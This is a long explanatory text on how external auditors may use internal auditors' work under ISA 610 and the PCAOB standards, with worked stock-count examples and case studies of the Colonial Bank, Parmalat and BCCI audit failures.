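Form AP leaves out the hours that internal auditors spend helping with the tests, so investors cannot tell how much checking the company's own staff did. They may have done a lot, because internal auditors visit subsidiaries, test controls and attend stock counts all year for the company's board and managers, and an external auditor who can use that work has less to do.

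The signing firm remains solely responsible for the opinion, however much of the internal auditors' work it uses. The international rules are in the IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). When it proposed the revision, the IAASB (2010) mentioned that some people thought the old rules did not reflect how external auditors should draw on internal auditors' knowledge, while others thought external auditors already relied on internal auditors too much.

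Under the revised standard, external auditors must ask internal auditors about the company's risks, but they never have to use internal audit's work to reduce their own testing.

### Whether the auditor can use the work at all

The external auditor first evaluates whether the internal audit department is objective, is competent, and works systematically with quality control. If the department fails on any of these, the external auditor cannot use its work as evidence.

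Objectivity is the ability to do the work without letting bias, conflicts of interest or other people's influence override professional judgement. It depends largely on whom the internal auditors answer to. It is a good sign if the example group's head of internal audit reports to the audit committee and the committee also sets the head's pay. The IAASB considers it a significant threat if the head reports to the finance director, because the internal auditors would be checking figures that their boss prepared. The external auditor could still use the work if there were enough other safeguards, such as direct access to the board.

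To judge competence, the external auditor looks at the internal audit department's size, training and knowledge of accounting. A department of six people may be too small to cover twenty companies. Its staff may also be good at testing payments to suppliers but know little about currency contracts.

The requirement for a systematic approach separates internal audit from a company's other checks. A head-office controller's monthly review of every subsidiary's figures is one of the company's own controls, even if it finds more errors than the internal auditors do, because it lacks the objectivity and the documented, quality-controlled method of an audit department. The external auditor can test whether the review works but cannot use it in place of audit work.

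Internal auditors must meet a minimum standard of both objectivity and competence before the external auditor can use their work. A very skilled department still fails if it answers to the finance director, as does a fully independent one in which nobody understands consolidation. Above the minimum, the external auditor can use more of the work as objectivity and competence improve.

An internal audit department may go by another name, and the company may hire a contractor to do the work. If the contractor is the external audit firm, the auditors might accept their colleagues' results too easily. The international ethics code calls this a *self-review threat* and prohibits the arrangement in some circumstances.

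### How much of the work to use

The external auditor must make all the significant judgements in the audit, including which risks matter, whether the tests were sufficient and whether the company's estimates are reasonable. For everything else, it should use less of the internal auditors' work when the tests require more judgement, the risk of misstatement is higher, or the internal auditors are less objective or less competent.

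Judgement and risk vary from one figure to another. In the example group, they might lead to this plan:

| Area | Judgement | Risk | Use of internal audit's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls over payments to suppliers | Little | Low | Most of the tests |
| Counting stock at the small sales companies | Little | Low | Most of the count visits |
| December sales in Brazil | Little for dates, more for contract terms | Significant | Matching some invoices to delivery notes |
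| Value of old stock in the United States | A lot | High | Background information |
| Existence of the cash in Singapore | Little | Significant | Background information, since the group auditor writes to the banks itself |

For significant risks, the IAASB lets auditors use internal audit's work only for procedures that involve limited judgement. It also warns that internal audit's work alone is unlikely to be enough unless the risk is low. The Singapore cash shows why the auditor has to consider risk as well as judgement. Comparing a bank statement with a ledger takes almost no judgement, but the evidence for 600 million euros depends on the statement being genuine.

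The quality of the internal audit department affects every row of the table. If the internal auditors are barely objective enough, the external auditor should do more of its own work, even on payments to suppliers.

A plan could be reasonable in every row and still leave too much of the work to the company's staff, so the external auditor must also evaluate whether it would be sufficiently involved in the audit as a whole. The 2013 text allows it, in some circumstances, to use internal auditors' audits of entire subsidiaries that are not significant to the group. If the internal auditors audited all sixteen small sales companies, the evidence for 800 million euros of revenue would come mostly from the group's own employees. The IAASB sets no percentage at which involvement becomes insufficient. The external auditor must tell the board how it plans to use internal audit's work, which gives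 the directors a chance to object.

### Testing the work and repeating some of it

The external auditor discusses its plans with the internal auditors beforehand. Agreeing on sample sizes and on how the internal auditors will record their work is useful because the external auditor has to check that work later. The external auditor must then read their reports and test the body of work it intends to use. The tests should establish whether the internal auditors planned, supervised and documented the work properly, whether they had enough evidence, and whether their reports match what they found.

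Paragraph 24 requires these tests to include *reperformance*, in which the external auditor independently repeats some of the internal auditors' procedures. The external auditor can examine the same items or, if that is not possible, similar ones. The IAASB considers reperformance more persuasive than interviewing the internal auditors, watching them work or reading their papers. The external auditor does not have to repeat work in every area, but is more likely to do so where the internal auditors used more judgement or the risk is higher.

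This rule is stricter than the one for component auditors, whose tests the group auditor may decide not to repeat. The difference makes sense because component auditors must be independent of the company.

External auditors still have to reperform only "some" of the internal auditors' work, so they could choose the easiest tests to repeat. Reperformance, like rereading a component auditor's file, is also more reliable at finding mistakes than at finding forged evidence.

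### Stock counts in the example group

Suppose the sixteen small sales companies each have a warehouse with about 3 million euros of stock, or 48 million in total. That is nearly five times the group's materiality, so the group auditor needs evidence that the stock exists. All sixteen count their stock on 31 December, so the group auditor would struggle to send people to every warehouse.

The internal auditors attend twelve of the counts and the group auditor attends the other four. At each of the twelve warehouses, an internal auditor recounts 50 product lines and compares them with the company's count sheet, for a total of 600 lines. The group auditor can use this work because the risk is low and counting boxes takes little judgement. Deciding whether old stock will ever sell takes more judgement, so the group auditor does that itself.

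The group auditor decides to recount 60 of the 600 lines. It could recount 30 lines at each of two warehouses or five lines at each of the twelve. If the internal auditors got 5% of their lines wrong and the mistakes are scattered at random, either plan has about a 96% chance of including at least one mistake.

The plans are not equally likely to find mistakes that are all in one place. Suppose one internal auditor copied the company's figures at one warehouse without counting anything, and half of those figures are wrong. If the group auditor visits two warehouses, it has a one in six chance of choosing that one. If it recounts five lines at every warehouse, it has about a 97% chance of finding a wrong figure, but it has to travel to all twelve, which it wanted to avoid. A sensible compromise would be to find out which internal auditor attended each count and visit one warehouse for each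 of them.

The visitor should arrive on the day of the count, because the stock will start to move again afterwards. If that is impossible, the group auditor can recount in January and use delivery notes to work back to the stock held on 31 December.

Suppose the internal auditor's sheet in Lisbon shows 1,200 pumps, matching the company's records, but the group auditor's visitor finds only 900. At 200 euros each, the difference is 60,000 euros. This is below the 100,000 euros at which the group auditor asks component auditors to report errors, but it matters because it casts doubt on the other 599 lines. The group auditor's next step depends on the cause.

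| Cause | What the group auditor does |
|---|---|
| A lorry took 300 pumps away between the two counts | Checks the delivery note and records that there was no error |
| The internal auditor counted 100 cartons as holding 12 pumps each, but they hold nine | Checks the same product at the other warehouses and asks how the internal auditors count closed cartons |
| The internal auditor copied the company's figure without counting | Stops using that person's work, recounts the stock and looks again at everything else that person did |

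Misreading the cartons is the most innocent error, but it could have the largest effect. If the lines the visitor recounted in Lisbon have a recorded value of 400,000 euros, the error is 15% of that value. The same rate across the 36 million euros of stock at the twelve warehouses would overstate it by 5.4 million, well above the 3.4 million limit for the small companies. This estimate is very rough because it relies on one product, but it would justify more counting.

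Copied figures cast doubt on the whole department. Paragraph 25 requires the external auditor to reconsider its original conclusions about the internal auditors. If a supervisor had reviewed the Lisbon sheet and noticed nothing, the department might fail the quality control requirement. The group auditor could not then use any of the department's work, and would have to replace the tests of supplier payments as well as the stock counts, probably in January. The auditor should also reconsider the bank reconciliations that the same department checked in Singapore in the spring.

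### Internal auditors as the external auditor's assistants

The external auditor can use the results of the internal auditors' own work. In *direct assistance*, the internal auditors instead carry out the external auditor's procedures under its direction, supervision and review. For example, the group auditor might borrow two internal auditors for a week in January to match invoices to delivery notes.

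The external auditor has to assess each of these people individually, and must ask them about interests or relationships that could affect their objectivity. Someone whose sister runs the Lisbon warehouse should not be checking its stock. Internal auditors may not give direct assistance with procedures that:

- involve significant audit judgements
- concern higher risks and need more than limited judgement
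- relate to work they have been involved in and that internal audit has reported, or will report, to managers or the board
- concern the external auditor's decisions about using internal audit

In an IAASB example that would apply to the Brazilian subsidiary's customer debts, an internal auditor may check that the list of debts shows correctly how overdue each one is, but the external auditor has to decide whether the company has set aside enough money for bad debts. It would also be inappropriate for internal auditors to take part in the audit team's discussion of fraud risks, choose the surprise tests or control the letters to banks, because each would give the company advance knowledge of the audit or a chance to interfere with it.

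Before the work starts, the company must agree in writing that the internal auditors may follow the external auditor's instructions and that it will not intervene in their work. The internal auditors must agree in writing to keep specific matters confidential and to report any threat to their objectivity. Even with these agreements, an internal auditor may hesitate to embarrass a future boss.

The more useful safeguard is probably the external auditor's duty to check some of the internal auditors' work against the underlying evidence. If an internal auditor has ticked 80 invoices, the external auditor must examine some of those invoices, not just read the list of ticks.

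### Why Britain and Australia ban direct assistance

Some regulators do not think these safeguards are enough. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 610 (Revised June 2013)* (2013) prohibits direct assistance. The ban covers any component auditor whose work the group auditor relies on, including those overseas. If the example group's parent were British, the US subsidiary's auditor could not use internal auditors as assistants on work for the group audit, even though US rules allow it.

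Australia has a similar ban, which *Auditing Standard ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013), from the country's auditing standards board (AUASB), says is meant to preserve auditor independence. The FRC's reason was presumably similar. The IAASB acknowledges that excessive use of direct assistance may affect how independent the audit appears. Its rules on direct assistance apply only where local law permits the practice, so a country can ban it and still comply with the international standard.

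The need for independence is a good reason to keep the company's employees off the audit team. Under the ISAs, internal auditors who give direct assistance are not formally members of the engagement team, so they do not have to meet its independence rules. Readers of the audit opinion would probably be surprised to learn that company employees had carried out some of the auditor's tests.

Under the bans, a British auditor may use stock counts that internal auditors did on their own initiative, but may not have the same people count the same stock under its direction, even though the supervised count would probably be better evidence. Supporters of the bans could answer that the auditor treats the unsupervised count as the company's work and tests it accordingly, while it might check its assistants' work less carefully. The IAASB tries to prevent this by stating that internal auditors will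 generally need more supervision than the firm's own staff.

### The American rules

The PCAOB's equivalent of ISA 610 is the much older AS 2605. Its text applied to audits from the end of 1991, and the PCAOB adopted it with the profession's other standards in 2003. It was called AU Section 322 until the end of 2016. A separate standard, AS 2201, governs audits of a company's internal controls and lets auditors use work from a wider group of people.

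| | ISA 610 | AS 2605 | AS 2201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work | Internal audit, including contractors | Internal audit | Internal audit, other company staff, and outsiders working for managers or the audit committee |
| What rules it out | Inadequate objectivity, competence or method | Insufficient competence or objectivity | Low competence or low objectivity |
| What reduces its use | More judgement, higher risk, weaker objectivity, lower competence | Larger amounts combined with higher risk or more subjective evidence | A riskier control, lower competence, weaker objectivity |
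| Check on the work | Tests that include reperformance | Tests of the same or similar items, and a comparison of results | AS 2605 also applies |
| Direct assistance | Allowed within fixed limits, unless local law forbids it | Allowed with supervision, review and testing | Allowed |

The checks are similar in substance. An American auditor in Lisbon would also recount some of the pumps, or some other product, and compare the result with the internal auditor's sheet. Under AS 2605, internal auditors' attendance at stock counts may reduce the number of locations the external auditor visits. But the standard doesn't list forbidden tasks for assistants or require written agreements, so an American auditor has more freedom to use internal auditors and less protection if their managers interfere.

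The PCAOB also allows an external auditor to divide responsibility with another independent audit firm, but never with internal auditors.

The PCAOB's AS 2605 lists the existence of cash among the claims that may have a low risk, for which internal audit's work might make direct tests by the external auditor unnecessary. This exception applies only to less material amounts where the risk is low. The Singapore balance clearly does not qualify because it is 60 times materiality, but a careless auditor who remembered only the example might think that it did.

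AS 2201 reflects a concern that auditors were doing too much of the work themselves. After the first audits of internal controls, the PCAOB (2005) reported that some auditors had not used other people's work as much as the rules permitted. When an external auditor repeats a control test that the company's own staff have already done, the company pays for both tests.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), internal auditors' professional body, still sees waste. Its *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment* (2026) cites a 2025 KPMG study in which most respondents spent over 60% of their internal audit hours on compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that requires reports on internal controls. Suppose the example group has ten internal auditors who work 1,600 hours each. Sixty percent of their time is 9,600 hours, nearly half of the 20,000 hours that the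 external audit takes. If the external auditor could use half of this work and spent one hour checking every four it used, it would save up to 3,600 hours, or 18% of the audit, assuming it would need as long as the internal auditors for the same tests. A worse internal audit department's work would need more checking, which could eliminate the saving.

The IIA wants the PCAOB to replace AS 2605's general criteria with an assessment of whether an internal audit department follows the IIA's standards, which it rewrote in 2024. Under its proposal, external auditors could also rely on an outside quality review and would treat professional certificates as a sign of competence. Clearer criteria might well make auditors' decisions more consistent. But the IIA would gain from the change, because it issues the best-known certificate. A department can also follow every standard while the company's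 finance director decides what it examines, so the external auditor would still have to look at how the department works in practice.

The IIA also argues that the gap between AS 2605 and ISA 610 leads to inconsistent reliance on internal auditors within international networks. It offers no figures, and the similarities in the table suggest that differences in the standards' wording would explain only part of any inconsistency. The PCAOB did not list the use of internal auditors as a potential focus in its June 2026 consultation on future standards. This may have changed, as CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports that the PCAOB updated its agendas around the start of October.

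### Colonial Bank

Colonial Bank, in Alabama, shows how little a second auditor can add when neither auditor examines the original documents. At its peak the bank had more than $25 billion in assets and 340 branches, according to Carrier Management (2018). The accounting firm Crowe Horwath did its internal audits, and PwC was its external auditor. Colonial's largest mortgage-banking customer was the lender Taylor Bean & Whitaker, whose chairman, Lee Farkas, ran a long fraud against the bank with the help of Colonial employees. Colonial and Taylor Bean both failed in August 2009, and Farkas was sentenced to 30 years in prison.

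Crowe, PwC, and state and federal bank regulators all missed the fraud, as did a third accounting firm that investigated after Colonial became suspicious of Taylor Bean. If four checkers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a fraud, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. More likely, their chances were not independent, perhaps because the people running the fraud also controlled much of what the checkers saw.

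The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and winds up failed banks, sued both firms. In its complaint, the FDIC (2012) alleged that Crowe consistently overlooked serious problems with the bank's controls and did not properly evaluate the controls over the programmes that financed Taylor Bean. It accused PwC of professional malpractice in its audit of the 2007 accounts. Crowe settled before the claims against it reached a judgment.

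After a trial without a jury, Judge Barbara Rothstein found PwC liable for professional negligence in December 2017. Among other things, she faulted the firm for not inspecting, or even asking to inspect, the documents behind some of Taylor Bean's mortgages. PwC replied that the fraudsters would have forged them. The judge accepted that nobody could know, but pointed to the testimony of Catherine Kissick, one of the main participants in the fraud. According to a summary from Temple University (2018), Kissick said "the jig would be up" if PwC had asked for just ten loan files.

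Ten files is a very small sample for a bank of that size. If one loan in ten had been false, a random ten would have included at least one false loan about 65% of the time. Kissick's testimony suggests that the odds of detection were better than this, since the fraudsters apparently expected the request itself to expose them. But she was guessing about something that never happened, and forgers with a few weeks' notice might have produced ten convincing files.

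PwC argued in its defence that many Colonial employees, beyond those who committed the fraud, had interfered with its audit. The court's treatment of the bank's parent company gave this argument some support. Business Law Today's *Potential Auditor Liability in the Wake of Colonial Bancgroup* explains that the parent could not hold PwC liable because the law attributed the employees' wrongdoing to the bank, and then to the parent that controlled it. An earlier ruling had prevented PwC from using the same defence against the FDIC. Business Alabama's *Who's Accountable for Bank Fraud?* reported that PwC called that ruling "novel" and intended to appeal.

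The judge's criticism of the missing loan files concerns PwC's own testing and does not depend on any use PwC made of Crowe's work. The case is therefore better evidence of the limits of reperformance than of an external auditor trusting an internal auditor too much. PwC had to go back to the loan files, because it could have repeated Crowe's tests on the same summaries and reports, agreed with Crowe on everything and still missed the fraud.

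Colonial hired Crowe, an outside firm, to do its internal audit. This avoided the self-review threat of hiring PwC for both the internal and external audits, and Crowe's auditors had no careers at the bank to protect, but they still missed the fraud.

The FDIC had sought as much as $2.1 billion from PwC, which argued that the FDIC could recover at most $306.7 million. The judge awarded damages in July 2018, and the two sides later settled for $335 million, according to the FDIC. Crowe, the internal auditor, had paid $60 million in April 2018, about 15% of the combined settlements, although such amounts reflect bargaining and legal risk as well as blame. One FDIC director opposed the PwC settlement because the firm had not admitted liability in writing (FDIC, *Dissent from Settlement with PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP (PWC) for Accounting Malpractice*, 2019).

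## Parmalat: a forged bank letter in a subsidiary audited by another firm

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003. A subsidiary in the Cayman Islands claimed to have 3.95 billion euros at Bank of America in New York, but the account did not exist. One genuine reply from the bank was enough to expose the fraud. The firm that audited the subsidiary had accepted a forged bank letter, and the firm that signed the group's audit report had accepted the subsidiary auditor's report.

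### How two firms came to share the audit

Grant Thornton's Italian firm became Parmalat's auditor in 1990. Italian law let a company appoint an audit firm for three years and reappoint it twice, so Parmalat had to change firms after nine years. It hired Deloitte's Italian firm in 1999 (Ferrarini and Giudici, *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement*, 2005). But Grant Thornton kept the audits of several subsidiaries (Business Report, *Parmalat unit fires auditors Grant Thornton*, 2004), including the Cayman company Bonlat Financing Corporation.

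This was allegedly the reason for creating Bonlat. Ferrarini and Giudici describe allegations that two Grant Thornton partners, Lorenzo Penca and Maurizio Bianchi, feared Deloitte would discover the invented assets in Parmalat's older offshore companies and suggested moving them to a new company that Grant Thornton could go on auditing. The authorities arrested both men on 31 December 2003. A few days earlier, Penca had said that "it was we who were victims of grave fraud", according to the Taipei Times (2003).

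### How Bonlat hid the losses

Lewis Kaplan, the New York federal judge who heard the American lawsuits, summarised the investors' allegations in *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (2009). They alleged that Parmalat was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in South America, and that its founder, Calisto Tanzi, and his family were also taking money out. The company needed new loans to cover the losses and pay its existing debts, and it could get them only as long as its accounts looked healthy.

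Parmalat hid bad debts by selling them to Bonlat. Suppose a Brazilian distributor owes Parmalat 100 million euros and will never pay. Parmalat should write off the debt, which would reduce its profit by 100 million. Instead it sells the debt to Bonlat at full price, so Bonlat owes Parmalat 100 million and the distributor owes Bonlat the same amount. When head office consolidates the accounts, the debt between the two group companies cancels out, but the distributor's debt remains at 100 million and the group records no loss. The bad debt is also now in a company that Deloitte does not audit.

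Bonlat then needed believable assets to offset its debts to the rest of the group. Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures* describes testimony that Parmalat's managers estimated each quarter how much debt Bonlat had built up, decided what results the group should report, and had staff forge documents to match. In one invented deal, Bonlat sold 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million. A Chilean subsidiary did sell milk to the same importer, but only 7,000 to 8,000 tons a year, so the invented deal equaled about 40 years of those sales.

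The SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, which Parmalat settled in July 2004, gives the size of the hole:

| Date | Invented or worthless assets in Bonlat |
|---|---|
| Bonlat's creation in 1998 | about $1.75 billion |
| End of 2001 | about $2 billion |
| End of 2002 | about $7 billion |
| September 2003 | about $10 billion |

### The letter and the bank's reply

Some of these assets were supposedly held in a Bank of America account. Fausto Tonna, then the finance director, testified that Parmalat's managers had picked the bank at random and created the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer, according to Storelli. The forged letter, dated 6 March 2003, stated that Bonlat held 3.95 billion euros in cash and securities on 31 December 2002. Grant Thornton used it to certify Bonlat's 2002 accounts.

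The SEC's *Complaint* of December 2003 does not specify how Grant Thornton requested the confirmation. If Parmalat's staff handled the request, the forgers only had to write the reply, but if Grant Thornton mailed the request to the bank, somebody must have intercepted it or supplied a false address.

Parmalat's problems became public over the autumn of 2003. Consob, Italy's securities regulator, put pressure on the company and on Deloitte. Deloitte reported that it could not confirm the value of a 497 million euro stake in Epicurum, a Cayman fund that also turned out to be fictitious. On 8 December Parmalat admitted that it could not pay a bond that was due. The next day Tanzi's son Stefano told a New York investment firm, which was considering buying the company, that the cash was not there and Parmalat had only 500 million euros.

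Consob then asked Grant Thornton to check Bonlat's account. Grant Thornton wrote to Bank of America, which replied in a three-line fax that Bonlat had no account and that the letter was false. Storelli dates the fax to 9 December, but Parmalat said the reply came on 17 December, according to CFO's *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*. Parmalat made the reply public on 19 December, and an Italian court declared the company insolvent on 27 December. Its debts at the end of September had been at least 14.3 billion euros, more than twice the 6.4 billion it had reported.

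### What reached Deloitte

On 14 April 2003, Deloitte signed its report on the 2002 accounts of Parmalat S.p.A., the main operating company, and its subsidiaries. Parmalat Finance Corporation's *Offering Circular*, a document for bond investors, reprints the report. Deloitte stated that other auditors had examined subsidiaries with 49% of total assets and 40% of revenue, and had "provided us with copies of their reports". It based its opinion partly on their work and did not name them.

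Total assets were 10 billion euros, so the other auditors' share was about 4.9 billion. Bonlat's supposed account was four-fifths of that if the accounts included its full balance.

Grant Thornton still audited Parmalat S.p.A.'s own accounts. Its report of 10 April, which Penca and Bianchi signed, relied on other auditors for subsidiaries that made up 77% of the company's shareholdings. Deloitte relied on other firms for half of the group's assets. Both reports disclosed this reliance, but a reader of both could not tell who had checked the cash.

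The letter also confirmed 3.95 billion euros in one subsidiary, while Parmalat S.p.A. and all its subsidiaries together reported only 3.5 billion of cash and marketable securities at the same date. There may have been a plausible explanation, such as some of Bonlat's securities being bonds issued by other group companies, which would cancel on consolidation. But anyone who compared the letter with the group accounts would have had to ask why the figures differed.

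Ferrarini and Giudici conclude that Deloitte never asked Grant Thornton how it had checked Bonlat's cash. They also argue that Italian rules were strict enough to require this. In October 1999, soon after Deloitte's appointment, a Milan court ruled against Price Waterhouse over its audit of the Ferruzzi group. The court held that a group auditor that uses another firm's work must check that firm's procedures and look at the supporting documents.

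### The warnings

In March 2001 Wanderley Olivetti, an auditor at Deloitte's Brazilian firm, asked Deloitte Italy about large balances between Parmalat's Brazilian company and Bonlat. He asked again a year later, this time about payments of 554 million dollars, according to *Deloitte 'bowed to pressure to stop Parmalat whistleblower'* (Nisse, 2005). On 5 April 2002 Tonna wrote in an email that he did not want "to hear another word about Olivetti" and would choose other auditors. The same day, a Deloitte Italy partner warned James Copeland, the chief executive of Deloitte's international body, that Parmalat might dismiss Deloitte worldwide.

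The Brazilian and Italian firms disagreed about whether the audit report on the Brazilian company should draw attention to the transactions, and Deloitte Italy asked the international body to "arbitrate". Copeland's appointee, Richard Murray, decided that leaving the transactions undisclosed was unacceptable. In May, Olivetti worded his concerns in a way that did not oblige Deloitte Italy to qualify its opinion on the group. Deloitte has denied that anyone pressured Olivetti.

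Because of Murray's decision, the transactions appeared in the Brazilian accounts, but the group accounts did not mention them. The international body checked whether Parmalat's Argentine company had disclosed a similar transaction, found that it had, and concluded that the problem was confined to Brazil. Kaplan found no evidence that the international body had asked Deloitte Italy whether Parmalat was pressing it to keep quiet.

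There were other signs. Deloitte's Luxembourg firm wrote in three reports that the directors of a Parmalat unit had not given enough evidence for the value of the unit's stakes in two other units. In December 2002 a Merrill Lynch analyst asked why Parmalat kept borrowing when its cash was growing, and advised clients to sell the shares. The analyst estimated that Parmalat paid 0.9 percentage points more on its debt than it earned on its cash. On 3.3 billion euros, that gap would cost about 30 million euros a year.

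### Where an independent check would have worked

Grant Thornton had the first chance to expose the forged letter. If it had written to the bank in early 2003, at an address it had found itself, it would presumably have received the same answer it got in December. But if its partners were part of the fraud, Deloitte Italy was the first firm that could have made an independent check.

Deloitte had 39 days between the date on the forged letter and its own report. In December, the bank seems to have needed no more than about a week to reply. Deloitte also had a reason to look much earlier, because Olivetti first asked about Bonlat in March 2001. Bonlat's invented assets were about 2 billion dollars at the end of that year. Writing to its supposed bank or its largest customers might have stopped the fraud before that figure grew fivefold.

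Reading Grant Thornton's file would have been less useful, because it contained the forged letter. The mismatch with the group accounts was perhaps the best chance of finding the problem from documents.

### Whether a network answers for its members

Investors and Parmalat's administrator, Enrico Bondi, sued the Deloitte and Grant Thornton networks as well as the Italian firms. Bondi filed his suit in Illinois in 2004 and sought 10 billion dollars from the two networks, according to Accounting Today's *Parmalat sues GTI, Deloitte*.

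The main legal question in the investors' case was control. Under New York law, a principal can be liable for its agent's acts only if the agent has agreed to act for the principal and the principal keeps some control. Deloitte's international body, Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, argued that its members were legally separate firms. In 2005 Kaplan let the investors' claims against both international bodies go forward, without deciding their merits. In January 2009 he had to decide whether the evidence against Deloitte was strong enough for a trial.

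Deloitte's international body set its members' audit methods, software and manuals, and reviewed each firm every three years. Its lawyers also handled legal matters for most of them. Other courts had held that common standards like these did not amount to control, but Kaplan also relied on the dispute between the Brazilian and Italian firms. Under the network's manual, members were to refer disagreements to the chief executive for resolution, and the two firms had done so in the Parmalat audit. Deloitte argued that Murray had only helped them reach a voluntary agreement. Kaplan ruled that a jury could reasonably believe either version. He also let the claims against Deloitte's American firm continue, partly because Copeland had run that firm and the international body at the same time.

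About a month later he refused to dismiss the claims against Grant Thornton's international body and its American firm, as Compliance Week reported. These rulings established only that a jury should hear the evidence, not that any network was liable.

The rulings give networks that want to limit their liability a reason to stay out of their members' audits. Deloitte's international body was more exposed because it had intervened in a member's audit, yet an international body that can overrule a member might have helped Olivetti. Storelli saw a similar irony in Deloitte's defence, which stressed the disunity that had let the Italian firm ignore its colleagues abroad.

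Deloitte settled with Parmalat in 2007 for 149 million dollars, about 1.5% of what Bondi had sought from the two networks. In July 2009, Bank of America agreed to a settlement worth 100 million dollars, not all of it in cash, according to JURIST's *Parmalat and Bank of America reach $100 million settlement* (2009).

Kaplan dismissed the company's own claims against Grant Thornton because Parmalat had itself benefited from the fraud by raising money for its business, Courthouse News reported. Colonial's parent company lost to PwC on similar grounds. In the Parmalat case, the appeals court was still making orders in Bondi's favour in September 2012, according to Justia's docket record, *In Re*. Italian scholars, according to Ferrarini and Giudici, reject Kaplan's reasoning because a company pays its auditor to watch its managers, so the auditor cannot use the managers' wrongdoing as a defence.

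In July 2004, Consob struck Grant Thornton's Italian firm off the register of firms allowed to audit listed companies, after finding that its procedures had been inadequate. Grant Thornton's international network also expelled the firm.

### Parmalat under today's rules

An auditor who used the revised ISA 600 would have several duties that lead to Bonlat.

| Duty of the group auditor today | What it would mean for Bonlat |
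|---|---|
| Start from the risks in the group accounts | Bonlat's supposed account equals nearly 40% of total assets, so it is near the top of the list |
| Evaluate a component auditor's tests in higher-risk areas | Deloitte asks Grant Thornton how it will verify the balance |
| Match audited figures to the group accounts | Deloitte needs an explanation of the gap between 3.95 and 3.5 billion euros |
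| Take sole responsibility for the opinion | Deloitte cannot point to other auditors for 49% of the assets |
| Stay alert for contradictory information | Olivetti's questions become a reason to examine Bonlat |

Together, these duties would have made it much harder for Deloitte to sign based on a Grant Thornton report. The earlier ISA 600 would also have covered Bonlat if the auditor had ranked companies by assets instead of revenue.

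The American rules would give Deloitte more room. Other auditors examined 49% of assets and 40% of revenue, and the PCAOB's limit for referred-to auditors is 50% of either. Deloitte could have divided responsibility with all of them, as long as they met the PCAOB's other conditions and the partner was satisfied with the comparison of risks. It would have had to name Grant Thornton, which would have helped investors who wondered why the old auditor was still there. But it would not have had to supervise Grant Thornton's work on the bank balance.

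Even the international rules do not explicitly require the group auditor to write to the bank directly. A plan to "obtain confirmation from Bank of America" is a good one, but a forged letter in the file makes it look as if someone has followed it. Guidance on bank letters from the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, is for audits where the auditor has decided to use them, so whether to request one remains a matter of judgement. An auditor who did not request one for a balance of this size would find the decision very hard to defend.

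None of these rules removes the commercial pressure either. The Tanzi family owned about 51% of the listed parent company, and under Italian law the shareholders appointed the auditor, so Tonna's threat to replace Deloitte was believable. A group auditor today can cite more duties in reply, but might still lose the client.

Banks have made forgery harder. The AUASB's standard form, *Bank Confirmation—Audit Request*, requires the bank to return the original directly to the auditor. Bank of America's *CPA Contact Lists* states that the bank accepts auditors' requests about domestic deposit accounts only through an electronic confirmation site, so an auditor who received a paper letter about such an account would have good reason to doubt it. For the bank's Merrill Lynch wealth management accounts, however, the list directs auditors to the financial adviser named on the statement and to a general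 telephone number. An auditor who calls the adviser named on a forged statement may reach the forger.

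## Other failures: BCCI, Steinhoff and NMC Health

A single letter to Bank of America exposed the fraud at Parmalat. Such letters were less reliable at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), because some of its large customers gave the auditors false confirmations. The firms that signed the audit reports of BCCI, the furniture retailer Steinhoff and the hospital operator NMC Health also relied on other auditors, but each audit failed in a different way.

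### BCCI

BCCI opened its first London branch in 1972 and spread to more than 60 countries before regulators closed it in 1991. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, and neither did much business where it was registered. The Luxembourg bank had 47 branches in 13 countries, the Cayman bank had 63 in 28 countries, and other group companies had 255 offices.

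Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, gave these figures to the House of Commons in a debate recorded in Hansard (1992), and said that BCCI's guiding principle was "divide and deceive". He was summarising the report of Lord Justice Bingham, who had investigated how the British authorities supervised the bank.

BCCI also divided its audits. Ernst & Whinney, now part of EY, audited the holding company and the Luxembourg bank, and Price Waterhouse, now part of PwC, audited the Cayman bank. By the time the arrangement ended, Ernst & Whinney audited 12 of the group's companies and Price Waterhouse 19, and neither had the right to examine the whole group.

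Suppose a shipping company owes the Luxembourg bank 50 million dollars and cannot pay. The Cayman bank lends the same amount to a company with a different name but the same owner, which uses the money to repay the Luxembourg loan. Ernst & Whinney sees a customer repay an old loan, and Price Waterhouse sees a new loan to an unfamiliar customer. Price Waterhouse later found loans in Bahrain that BCCI had made partly to repay bad loans elsewhere, but by then it was auditing the whole group.

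The danger of splitting the audit became clear after 1985, when the Cayman bank's treasury department reported losses of about $500 million, as much as BCCI's entire capital. Ernst & Whinney, the holding company's auditor, said it first heard of the problem on 13 February 1986. That May it threatened to resign unless it could audit the whole group and BCCI improved its management and records. BCCI agreed to changes, but Ernst & Whinney left anyway, and Price Waterhouse took over the worldwide audit from 1987.

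Nelson told the Commons that the full extent of the fraud began to emerge only after this change, when the bank's regulators had also started to work together. This suggests that the split helped to hide the fraud. But Price Waterhouse took about three more years to take its concerns to the Bank of England, and its Cayman firm had audited the Cayman bank, where much of the fraud took place, since 1975.

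Price Waterhouse had plenty of evidence of problems at BCCI in its own files. In April 1986 it told BCCI that staff in the Cayman office usually could not name the customers behind its numbered accounts. In its 1987 audit it noted that loans to one shipping group had reached $318 million, or 23% of BCCI's capital, and that it had inadequate financial information about them. It still gave clean opinions and accepted management's promises to keep better records.

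The turning point seems to have been a tip from an employee, who warned Price Waterhouse in October 1989 about possible fraud and holes in the accounts (Blackhurst, *'Deep Throat' started rout of BCCI*). Early in 1990 the firm took its concerns to the Bank of England. It still signed the 1989 accounts that April, after the government of Abu Dhabi promised to cover the losses. The government and related institutions owned more than 77% of the bank. The Bank of England moved to close BCCI only after Price Waterhouse sent it a much fuller report in June 1991, as the Chancellor explained to Parliament (Hansard, 1992).

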